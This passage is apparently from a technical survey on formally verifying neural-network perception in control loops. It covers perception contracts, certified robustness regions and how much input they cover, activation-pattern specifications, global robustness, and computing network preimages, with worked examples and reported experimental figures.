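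They divided the states into 40 regions and learned a separate contract for each. With the relaxed invariant and speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, their most flexible trees succeeded in all 40. In a second example, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn, they used 7,733 images and succeeded in all 25 regions.

One of the contracts covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of centre and pointing slightly towards it. An error is positive if it makes the car steer less sharply towards the centre. If the offset error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the heading error stay below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°. It also accepts sums up to 0.415 if the heading meets a further condition. It sets no limit on negative errors, which make the car steer harder towards the centre.

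The correctness check uses Gurobi, which approximates trigonometric functions and computes in floating point, so it sometimes returned "counterexamples" that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract when Gurobi returned only such counterexamples, and they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

Conformance is the larger problem. In 10 of the 40 regions, some training images led to actions that broke the invariant. The contracts for those regions exclude these images, so the network is known not to conform to them. A proof based on the other 30 regions would have to show that the car never enters these 10.

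To test the contracts, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each. With the relaxed invariant and a constant speed, the contracts classified about 99.9% of the pairs correctly in the 30 safe regions and 80 to 89% in the other regions. A contract is correct on a pair if it accepts an estimate that preserves the invariant or rejects one that breaks it. These figures therefore don't measure how often the network conforms to the contract. A contract could score 100% even if the network failed often, because rejecting a failure counts as correct.

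The contracts can, however, reveal failures that cause no accident during a drive. In one image, the perception software detected two lanes where there were three. The resulting action preserved the invariant at low speed but would not have at a higher speed. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed. Checking the contract requires the true position, so it can be done on an instrumented test track but not on an ordinary road.

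### Removing the conditions that break a contract

If no contract is both correct and realistic for every condition in E, the proof can cover fewer conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) automates the choice of which conditions to keep. Its algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and computes every state the vehicle could reach if the outputs stay within the contract. If some of those states violate the safety requirement, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, shrinks E around normal conditions and tries again. If all the states reachable at some moment violate it, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

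The algorithm was first applied to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The environments in E varied in ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2 with 1.0 as normal, and in sun angle, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a contract under which the aircraft stayed inside the required approach corridor.

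The algorithm removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed conditions with nearly normal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, and sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians. There, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for the dimness.

The second system was a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

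| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on sampled images | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm found the right boundary, but the contract does not explain the safe landings. The safety theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, and only 98.6% of the about 30,000 estimates from the 30 runs did. On average, about 14 estimates per run violated it. One run also left the set of states calculated to be reachable, although it stayed within the corridor.

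*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, which requires the aircraft to converge towards its planned path. It checks correctness by applying CROWN, a linear bound propagation tool, to the equations of motion. It still assesses conformance from samples, some of which are Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports.

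### From an output to the possible states

While the program runs, it knows the output y but not the true state. The preimage of the contract reverses the direction:

> M⁻¹(y) = { s : y is in M(s) }

If the network conforms, the true state is in this set. The program can then choose an action that is safe for every state in the set. A program can do the same with the sets of poses that certified pose estimation computes from an image.

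A contract that is good for a proof may be poor for this purpose. If the network in the lane example outputs m = 0.2, the largest correct contract implies only that the offset is between −0.5 and 0.7 m. A contract that limits the error to 0.1 m narrows the range to between 0.1 and 0.3 m, but fewer networks conform to it.

Miao and colleagues used preimages to correct a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. The program takes the riskiest state in the preimage that still satisfies the invariant, then gives the controller the reading a perfect sensor would produce in that state. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect readings, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and kept the nine safe. The corrected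 drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect readings.

Miao and colleagues learned the preimage from data instead of deriving it from a proved contract. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, on about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates. Running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a range of possible states. This range contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, true states in the logs fell outside the range, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to this. They add that any method that learns the preimage from data would have the same problem.

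Their safety theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. Steering can violate this assumption. In the earlier example, the offsets range from −0.5 to 0.7 m. If risk is the distance from the centre, the riskiest state is 0.7 m, so the program moves the car 0.35 m to the right. If the car was really at −0.5 m, it ends at −0.85 m even without wind. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their own risk measure by trial, so this assumption also rests on tests.

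*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested a similar idea on a real quadcopter. A trained network turns each camera estimate of a landing pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter moves and measures again. It landed correctly in all 10 runs, whereas a version that relied on every estimate failed in 9 of 10. The ellipsoid missed the pad 0.19% of the time with the camera settings used in training, but 11.05% of the time when a longer image buffer delayed the pictures, so E has to include the camera's timing as well as the weather.

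### What supports each premise

The full argument that a loop with a perception contract is safe has four premises:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The system starts in a state that satisfies I | earlier code, or a restriction on the starting states |
| The motion model includes every motion of the real vehicle | assumption |
| Correctness | a solver or reachability analysis, for all outputs in M(s) |
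| Conformance | tests on sampled images |

Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove conformance, because no formal specification says which images belong to which true state. This is true for a real camera, but with a camera model g, a network verifier can check the conformance condition directly. The decision-tree contracts suit such a query because they consist of linear inequalities. The proof would then depend on the fidelity premise instead of on tests of the network. Size is also an obstacle. LaneNet takes 512 × 256 pixel colour images as input, and Li and colleagues (2023) say their own perception software is well beyond the reach of network verifiers.

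### Certificates around sampled photographs

Robustness certificates need no camera model, so they might seem able to replace the tests. Return to the two-pixel camera at constant brightness, and photograph the road from every tenth of a metre between −0.7 and 0.7 m. Let the network be

```
t    = x1 − x2
f(x) = t/0.4 + 750 · ReLU(0.004 − |t − 0.02|)
```

The first term is the exact offset. The second is a spike that is zero unless t is within 0.004 of 0.02. At the photographed positions t is a multiple of 0.04, so the network's estimate is exact in all 15 photographs.

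We now certify a ball of radius 2/255 around each photograph. Within a ball, t changes by at most 0.0157, not quite enough to reach the spike. The verifier can therefore prove that the estimate varies by less than 4 cm. Each ball contains the images from offsets up to 3.9 cm away. For all those offsets, the certificates prove that the network satisfies the contract from 2d − 1.2 to 2d + 1.2.

The car can also be at d = 0.05, halfway between two photographs. At that position, t = 0.02 and the network outputs 3.05, although the contract allows at most 1.3. The program then moves the car about 1.5 m to the right, far outside the invariant. The network therefore does not conform to the contract, even though all 15 tests passed and all 15 certificates are valid.

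Random tests could miss the fault too. The estimate violates the contract only in a band about 1.2 cm wide, so the network conforms at 99.2% of offsets. A test at 100 random offsets would have about a 43% chance of missing the band.

With a photograph every 7 cm, the balls would overlap and the verifier would find the spike in the ball around d = 0.07. But we know 7 cm is close enough only because we have a formula for the camera. On a real road, a lane marking or a shadow could enter the picture between two positions, putting the images there outside every ball.

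Certificates can still strengthen the tests by extending each passed test to every image within two brightness steps per pixel, so the result also covers small sensor noise at that position. To cover positions between the tested ones, the verifier needs a map from states to images, such as the one Estornell and colleagues use to bound the pixels over a continuous range of states.

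## How much of the input space certified regions cover

Coverage is the share of inputs or states for which a certificate gives a usable guarantee. It depends heavily on what is being counted, and three measures are easy to confuse:

```
volume    the share of all possible inputs that lie in a certified region
use       the probability that an input met in operation lies in one
states    the share of the state space in the universal preimage
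```

The control loop with the two-pixel camera shows how far apart they can be. Its two certificates cover balls of radius 0.39 around (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that the network is in fact always right and that the wind and the brightness vary uniformly within their limits. In the long run, the coverage is:

| Measure | Covered |
|---|---|
| Volume: the square of all two-pixel images | 48% |
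| Use: images the camera takes while the program runs | 43% |
| States: offsets on the 4 m road | 85% |

The 85% consists of the offsets from 0.3 to 2 m on each side of the lane centre. Coverage cannot exceed 87.5% with balls centred on normal-brightness images, because no such ball reaches offsets within 0.25 m of the centre.

A good controller keeps the car near the centre, where the certificates are missing. The car in this loop settles within 0.4 m of the centre and is at least 0.3 m away on only one pass in twelve. On the other eleven, the image may fall in a certified ball if the light is favourable, but the car's position alone doesn't guarantee it. So a proof may cover 85% of the states while the car spends 92% of its time in the rest. That did no harm in this loop because the invariant tolerated wrong answers near the centre.

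### Volume

An image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the possible images form a 784-dimensional unit cube. A box with ε = 0.1 has sides of length 0.2 and fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of that cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Boxes around all 60,000 training images would raise the total to about 10⁻⁵⁴³. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and a box with ε = 8/255 fills about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of its cube. Even at ε = 0.4, where a mid-grey pixel could turn almost black or almost white, a box fills only about 10⁻⁷⁶ of the MNIST cube.

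These numbers are a poor measure of how many real inputs the certified regions cover. A random point in the cube looks like grey static, and no camera or scanner will ever produce most of the images in it. A region could contain every digit that anyone has ever written and still have almost no volume. Conversely, the average brightness of random static is very close to 0.5, so a certificate for all images with an average brightness above 0.4 would cover nearly the whole cube but almost no handwritten digits, which are mostly black.

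### What certified accuracy counts

The most widely reported figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, such as 66.04% for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. At that accuracy, about two thirds of the test photographs could each serve as the centre of a new certified ball. The figure doesn't measure how many new photographs fall inside existing certified balls.

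Verified robust accuracy is the share of images on which the network is both correct and certified. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) show in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if an attacker may alter every image in any way by up to ε, the network's accuracy on the altered images is at least its verified robust accuracy on the originals. (The ℓp norms are a family of distance measures that includes ℓ∞.) If the network is right on an image and has a certificate there, it gives the altered image the same answer, which is still right as long as the alteration hasn't changed the true label. The theorem therefore assumes that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays constant within ε of every image that can occur.

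This result applies to fresh images, which makes it stronger than a list of certified training examples. But it is an average, so it doesn't show whether the next image is one of the 66%, and it can't support a triple that must hold for every state satisfying the precondition.

A program can find out by running the certifier on each image as it arrives:

```
if the certifier succeeds at x then y := f(x) else y := fallback
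```

Mangal and colleagues call this inference-time certification. When the test passes, any original within ε of the received image would have got the same answer. A proof can use this if it already assumes that the network is right on clean images, because the certificate extends that assumption to noisy or altered ones. Without that assumption, the test shows only that the answer is stable. With the network above, the fallback would run on up to a third of images. Mangal and colleagues also point out that an attacker can exploit the test by making it fail more often.

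The certifier must also be fast. Mangal and colleagues favour networks trained to have a small, known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. The certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by this constant. In the two-pixel network, the margin is the difference between the pixels and changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so certifying any new image takes one subtraction and one division. At (0.7, 0.3), the margin of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the nearest tie.

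Even simple certifiers can be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three exploitable flaws in a Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. One was a bug in how the certifier computed the Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. Anyone who could choose a network's starting weights could make the certifier certify images that were not robust, even after robust training. Another came from floating-point arithmetic. Certified accuracy computed with such a tool could overstate the real figure.

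### New images inside old regions

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports the coverage figure relevant to a precondition. It found that 0% of MNIST test images lie in certified balls around training images.

In a comparison of every pair of MNIST images that show the same digit, even the closest pair in each class was well over 0.05 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so a certified region of that size around one of these images contains no other image of the same digit. If one person's "1" lies a single pixel to the left of another's, the distance is close to 1, as it was for small rotations.

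Enlarging a certified ball to cover more inputs can fail because the ball reaches a misclassified input before it reaches the test image. In one example, the closest training image to a test image of a "1" had an adversarial example at distance 0.2, which the network classified as an 8. The test image was much further away. Even a perfect verifier could not certify a ball around that training image large enough to include the test image, because the ball would also contain the adversarial example.

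The 0% figure is for one dataset of digits, MNIST, and small radii. The share could be much higher for a fixed camera watching an unchanging scene, where successive frames may differ by little more than sensor noise. A camera on a car or an aircraft is closer to the MNIST case because it moves between frames.

### Clusters of labelled data

To get larger regions, *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs into clusters and tries to certify each cluster as a whole. It starts with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and sets k to the number of labels. It then keeps splitting clusters with mixed labels until every cluster has only one label. Each cluster's region is a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from that centre. A verifier checks each wrong label separately, so a region can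 be safe against some wrong labels even if it isn't safe against all of them.

On one of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, about 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues ran the verifier Reluplex on the 40 densest, for up to 12 hours each:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
| Safe against some, time ran out on the others | 9 |
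| Time ran out on all | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

(These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't account for the other four.) The network's developers said that a realistic counterexample should share its heading and speeds with nearby inputs that the network gets right. A search restricted to such counterexamples no longer found any in two of the six clusters. The developers accepted the remaining counterexamples as valid but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

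The certified regions are smaller than the clusters. DeepSafe grouped the ACAS Xu inputs by Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't express, so it verified a flat-faced ℓ1 ball of the same radius r, in which the absolute changes to the inputs add up to at most r. In five dimensions, the ℓ1 ball fills only about 5% of the Euclidean ball that contains it.

The method found no safe cluster among the ten densest in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. The verifier found counterexamples for every wrong digit in eight of the clusters, and for all but one wrong digit in the other two.

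DeepSafe also requires a much stronger assumption about labels than a small ball does. It assumes that every input within the average distance of the centre has the cluster's label, on the evidence that the known inputs nearby have it. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the data are unrepresentative, the network's label can match the cluster's and still be wrong for part of the region. For ACAS Xu, experts can at least check the assumption against distances and angles.

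### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues use the network's activation patterns to define regions. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern lists some ReLUs that must be active and others that must be inactive, and its region is the set of all network inputs that meet these conditions.

To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training images of a "1" through the network and count how often each ReLU is active. With a setting δ = 0.99, a ReLU joins the "active" list if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and the "inactive" list if it is active for at most 1%. Lowering δ puts more ReLUs on the lists, which makes the region smaller:

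| δ | Test images of a "1" that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other test images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network answers "1" for every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input cube. This one certificate covers 84% of unseen images of a "1", while balls around the training data cover none.

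The proof behind the 84% figure is only for the digit 1, though the paper's abstract presents the figure as if it applied to all of MNIST. At the same setting, the patterns for all ten digits together would contain 78% of the test images. They would also contain 24 images of the wrong digit, so for some digits, proving that the network gives the same answer throughout the pattern would guarantee some wrong answers.

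In the two-pixel network, the pattern "first hidden unit active, second inactive" holds exactly when the left pixel is brighter than the right one. The network's answer is +1 throughout that region, and the region's universal preimage is every offset above zero, including the band that no ball could reach. Pixel noise of 0.02 reduces this to offsets above 0.1 m. The mirror-image pattern covers the other side, and together the two patterns cover 95% of the road. With the same noise, the balls covered 80%, because a box cannot follow the diagonal line between the two answers as a pattern can.

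Using an activation pattern in a program proof is harder when the network is large. The image premise becomes "every image that the camera can take in these states activates these ReLUs and leaves those inactive". Nobody can judge that by looking at a road, so the premise needs a camera model, as a premise about a ball does. The 84% comes from counting test images, so it measures how often the pattern applies in use rather than what share of the states it covers.

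A program could instead check the pattern at run time, which takes almost no extra computation because the network computes the pattern anyway. But the program would then also have the network's answer, so a proof that the answer is "1" would add nothing. The useful evidence is in the last column of the table, which shows that at δ = 0.99, none of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the pattern. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but this would be an odd definition because the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check.

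Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls, by certifying only the inputs in a ball that follow the pattern. They tested this on seven MNIST images for which the plain certificate had failed at the competition's radius. With δ = 0.99, they certified all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.9, they certified three of seven images at ε = 0.12, ruling out only one wrong label for each. They describe this as an input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger than before, but that factor compares whole balls, and the certificate covers only the inputs that follow the pattern. Volume is also a poor measure of coverage, because a ball can grow by that factor without taking in another photograph.

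*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work and makes the same argument about ACAS Xu. It contrasts the region that a learned pattern covers with the small boxes that can be verified around reference points in the "weak left" part of the input space.

### Splitting the state space

If the network's input is a physical state, or an image that a camera model generates from one, the verifier can start with the whole state space and split it into cells instead of certifying regions around chosen centres. It keeps the cells it can prove, discards those with a counterexample, and splits the rest again. This calculation also gives the coverage, and the undecided cells show exactly where the guarantee is missing.

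With the formula for the two-pixel camera, plain interval propagation got stuck at 0.25 m, and splitting the offsets alone doesn't help. The brightness range has to be split too. If each piece has width β, the undecided band shrinks to β/0.4 on each side:

| Pieces of the brightness range | Undecided band on each side | Offsets covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cm | 87.5% |
| 2 | 12.5 cm | 93.75% |
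| 10 | 2.5 cm | 98.75% |
| 100 | 2.5 mm | 99.875% |

Coverage approaches 100% but never reaches it, because the answer changes at the lane centre and any cell containing that change stays undecided. Halving the width of the undecided band doubles the work. The work grows faster with more dimensions, because the undecided cells form a layer along the whole decision boundary. Halving the thickness of that layer takes about 16 times as many cells for a network with five inputs, and about 2³⁰⁷¹ times as many for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting is therefore practical for networks with state inputs but not for those with pixel inputs.

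The braking proofs with a learned camera model also divided the state space into cells, and the best analysis at ten control steps per second left 7.4% of them undecided. That figure says nothing about how often the car visits those cells. (Other algorithms start from the required answer and compute the region backwards, so they don't need a grid.)

### Global robustness

A more ambitious approach is to drop the regions and prove robustness everywhere at once:

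> for all inputs x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then f(x) and f(x′) are the same class.

No classifier with more than one answer can satisfy the requirement that inputs within ε of each other always get the same answer. A straight line between two inputs with different answers can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The answer must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample.

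*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) gets around this by ignoring inputs about which the network is unsure. Confidence here is the top class's share after each score has been exponentiated and the results scaled to add up to 1. The property then applies only if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this version too strict for some networks that seem perfectly safe, and they propose a weaker one:

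```
asymmetric   if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x exceeds τ,
             then f(x) and f(x′) are the same class
symmetric    if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x and at x′ exceeds τ,
             then f(x) and f(x′) are the same class
```

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog" with 95% confidence, but changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ = 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the program rejects every answer with confidence below 80%.

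If the two-pixel network's scores are 20·h1 and 20·h2, its confidence exceeds 90% when the pixels differ by more than 0.11. For the camera, this means an offset of more than 27.5 cm at any brightness. The asymmetric property holds for ε up to 0.054. The symmetric property holds for ε up to 0.109, twice as far, because two confident images with opposite answers are separated by the whole uncertain strip.

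Suppose, in a program proof, that the real image is within ε of a clean image that the network is known to classify correctly. Under the asymmetric property, the program only has to check the network's confidence on the image it received. The symmetric property also requires high confidence on the clean image, which the program never receives, so this condition needs a separate argument, made in advance, for every state in the precondition.

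Both properties can also hold but be useless because no input meets their conditions. For example, dividing all the scores of the two-pixel network by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but its confidence never gets above 51%, so both properties hold for every ε. A global proof therefore has to come with a figure for how often the confidence exceeds τ in use.

Global properties take a lot of computation to verify because the verifier has to track two inputs through the network together. If it analyses the two runs separately and subtracts the results, it loses the information that the inputs were close. For one tiny network in the 2026 paper, analysing two identical runs separately bounds their difference only between −1 and 1, although the true difference is zero. Athavale and colleagues instead carry bounds on the difference through the network along with the bounds on each run. They write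 each pair of inputs as one shared value plus an independent change of up to ε/2 for each input. With inputs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, this covers exactly the pairs that are at most 0.1 apart.

The tool TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The previous state of the art was 15 ReLUs. The benchmarks include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity on wearable devices. This is a large advance, but these networks are still small compared with those that process camera images.

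### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

In the MNIST study, no new image fell inside an old ball, so the usefulness of the balls is open to question. Geng and colleagues call the usual practice "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting, because the specification covers only the reference data and their immediate surroundings. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network should never receive inputs outside the set that occurs in operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them.

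Mangal and colleagues take two further objections to norm balls from the security literature. Norm balls are too small, because a real attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign or rotate an image and needn't keep to a limit on pixel changes. They are also too large, because hardly any attacker controls every pixel. Companies also deploy networks with known adversarial examples and seldom use certified defences, despite a decade of research and thousands of papers.

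Defenders of local robustness certificates first argue that robustness to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If a change that no human can see alters a network's answer for a picture of a dog, the network relies on something other than what makes it a picture of a dog. Failing this requirement is a good reason to distrust a network, but a program proof needs a reason to trust it, and meeting the requirement gives much less reason for that.

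They also argue that methods developed for norm balls apply to more meaningful input changes. The certificates for camera movements and the proofs with camera models support this argument, because both rely on verifiers developed through years of work on norm balls in pixel space.

They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images have the same meaning, so an ℓp distance is the best substitute available. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. This seems right for images in general. But a proof about one car on one road only requires knowing which images a given state can produce, which we can at least investigate with a camera model or a survey of the road.

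Mangal and colleagues cite work in which more accurate perception led to stronger formal guarantees of system-level safety, and in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate where they were locally robust. This evidence connects local robustness to safety only indirectly, through a correlation with accuracy. If accuracy is what strengthens the guarantee, measuring accuracy is simpler.

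Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Geng and colleagues count how many new images lie in regions certified beforehand, and find none. Mangal and colleagues count how many new images could get a certificate of their own, and find that most could on good networks. A precondition depends on the first figure, because the proof is completed before the image exists. A run-time check and a bound on the probability of failure both depend on the second.

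The radii still limit both uses. Mangal and colleagues illustrate the progress of certified training with an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255, where ℓ2 is straight-line distance. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 1/255 moves it a distance of √3,072/255, or about 55/255, so the brighter photograph lies outside the ball around the original.

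## Computing the precondition from the desired output

A certified ball is built around a data point, and we then have to work out which states it covers. We can also start from the outputs that the program needs and compute the inputs that produce them.

### The weakest precondition of a network call

In the lane program, working backwards through an assignment meant replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. A network call is an assignment with a very long right-hand side. The weakest precondition of y := f(x) for the postcondition "y is in Y" is therefore "f(x) is in Y", which describes the set

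> f⁻¹(Y) = { x : f(x) is in Y }.

The preimage f⁻¹(Y) is the set of inputs that the network f maps into the desired output set Y. It is the weakest valid precondition because any input outside it leads to an output outside Y. When a camera produces the network's input g(s, e) from the state s and other factors e, the weakest precondition on the state is the universal preimage of f⁻¹(Y) under g, which is the set of states s for which f(g(s, e)) is in Y for every e in E.

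For the two-pixel network, h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2, so the exact preimage of +1 is the set of images with x1 > x2. If only the brightness varies, the weakest precondition is d > 0, the same range that the activation pattern gave. The certified balls guaranteed +1 only for d ≥ 0.3.

The extra 30 cm is enough to prove that the first lane program to call the network brings a car from within 0.7 m of the centre to within 0.35 m in one pass, which could not be proved with the balls. In the loop with wind, the invariant tightens from |d| ≤ 0.7 to |d| ≤ 0.4 without a run-time test. With pixel noise of 0.02, no method can get below 0.1 m, because closer to the centre the noise can actually change the network's answer to −1.

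### Which approximations are sound

A ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU switches, so the exact preimage of linear output conditions is a union of polytopes (regions with flat faces). The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) reports that an exact method took about 50 minutes per output on a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs, so larger networks need an approximation.

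A subset U of the preimage is a sound precondition, because every input in U gives an output in Y. A superset V is not a sound precondition, because it guarantees only the converse, that any output in Y came from an input in V.

A superset V of the inputs that the network maps into Y can still give a precondition if Y is the set of unsafe outputs. Every input outside V is then safe, so "x is not in V" is a sound precondition.

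### Filling the preimage from inside

Zhang and colleagues build a subset with linear bound propagation. The user describes the desired outputs by linear inequalities, such as "class 1 scores at least as high as class 2", and chooses a box of inputs to search. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each inequality, it finds a linear function of the input that is a lower bound on the difference between the two sides throughout the box. Where all these functions are non-negative, the output is a desired one, so that part of the box is a polytope inside the preimage.
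2. The linear bounds have one adjustable slope for each ReLU that can switch. The algorithm tunes these slopes to make the polytope as large as possible.
3. It estimates from random samples how much of the preimage is still missing in each region. It then cuts the worst region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the cases in which a chosen ReLU is on and off.
4. It repeats the process on the pieces. The result is a union of polytopes that do not overlap.

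The total volume never shrinks from one round to the next, so the user can stop at any time. The sampling only guides the search, and soundness depends on the linear bounds alone. To prove a claim such as "at least 90% of this box gives the desired output", Zhang and colleagues also compute the exact volume of the polytopes.

On the two-pixel network, let t = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1 over the square of all images. The linear bounds are h1 ≥ t and h2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.5t. Together they give h1 − h2 ≥ 1.5t − 0.5, which is non-negative from t = 1/3 upward. One cut improves this result, by an amount that depends on where it falls:

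| Cut | Guaranteed +1 | Share of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| None | t ≥ 1/3 | 44% |
| Input x1 at 0.5 | t ≥ 0.2 in one half, t ≥ 0.25 in the other | 59% |
| First ReLU at t = 0 | t ≥ 0 | 100% |

Under the camera, the first row guarantees the answer only from 0.83 m, which is worse than the balls, while the last row covers every positive offset. (The algorithm works with "≥", so the proof must exclude ties separately.)

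The 2023 experiments set a target of 90% of the preimage's volume for the first two tasks below and 75% for the others:

| Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Polytopes | Covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 | 20 | 3 or 4 | 93.7% | 0.7 s |
| Climb or descend advice for aircraft | 4, one of them fixed | 21 | 12 | 91.0% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 32 | 76.5% | 27 s |
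| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 × 64 | 159 | 75.0% | 135 s |
| Handwritten digit, ball of radius 0.08 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 522 | 75.1% | 306 s |
| Handwritten digit, ball of radius 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 733 | 16.5% | 507 s |

The aircraft network's inputs are the relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so each polytope is already an assertion about the state. In one scenario, the intruder was below and descending while the user's own aircraft was climbing. Six polytopes, found in 5.6 seconds, guaranteed the output "clear of conflict" for 90.8% of the states.

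The method also gives a usable result where an ordinary verifier only reports failure. For one range of pole and cart states, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the required property did not hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found two polytopes that covered 94.9% of the states where the property did hold, and a program could use these polytopes as its precondition.

### Enclosing the preimage from outside

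*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes supersets of the preimage. For a chosen direction in the input space, INVPROP bounds how far the preimage can extend that way. Any sound bound gives a flat boundary with the whole preimage on one side, and many such boundaries together enclose it.

Finding the exact extent is NP-complete, so INVPROP replaces each ReLU with linear bounds. It then attaches a non-negative multiplier to each condition on the output. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can tighten the bound by gradient ascent on the multipliers and stop at any point.

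INVPROP also uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network. To enclose the two-pixel preimage of +1, we look for a lower bound on t when h1 ≥ h2. The linear bounds are h1 ≤ 0.5t + 0.5 and h2 ≥ −t, so 0.5t + 0.5 ≥ −t, which gives t ≥ −1/3. This new limit on t tightens the upper bound on h1, and repeating the step raises the limit to −1/7, then −1/15, and so on towards the true value of 0.

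After three rounds, the superset for +1 still includes cars up to 17 cm right of the centre, where the network answers −1, so it would be a false precondition for +1. But the same calculation for −1 shows that the network cannot answer −1 when t > 1/15. An offset above 17 cm therefore guarantees +1 and is a sound precondition, obtained from the superset for −1.

Kotha and colleagues apply this idea to collisions. They combine a controller and its equations of motion into one network, so the preimage of an obstacle is the set of states that hit it one step later. To look further ahead, they chain copies of the network. On a benchmark with a two-dimensional state, they looked up to ten steps ahead with 40 boundaries. In 18 seconds, they computed a superset with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. The earlier tool ReBreach-LP took 43 seconds to compute a set with 4,021 times the true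 volume.

For a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state, they bounded only the three position coordinates. The resulting box had a volume of 0.0000249 and took 214 seconds, against 0.064 and 662 seconds for ReBreach-LP with 15,625 subdivisions. (That makes it about 2,570 times smaller, although the paper's text says 257.)

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the polytope method to compute both subsets and supersets of the preimage. On the spacecraft task, its superset had 1.25 times the preimage's volume after 50 seconds, while a newer version of INVPROP produced one with 1.38 times the volume after 358 seconds. On the cart-pole task, INVPROP's superset was tighter, at 1.12 times the volume compared with 1.24, but took 225 seconds instead of 6.

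Preimages can also help with training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) presents a method that approximates the set of states in which a learned safety certificate violates its conditions, then uses that set to guide further training. A separate verifier must still provide the final guarantee.

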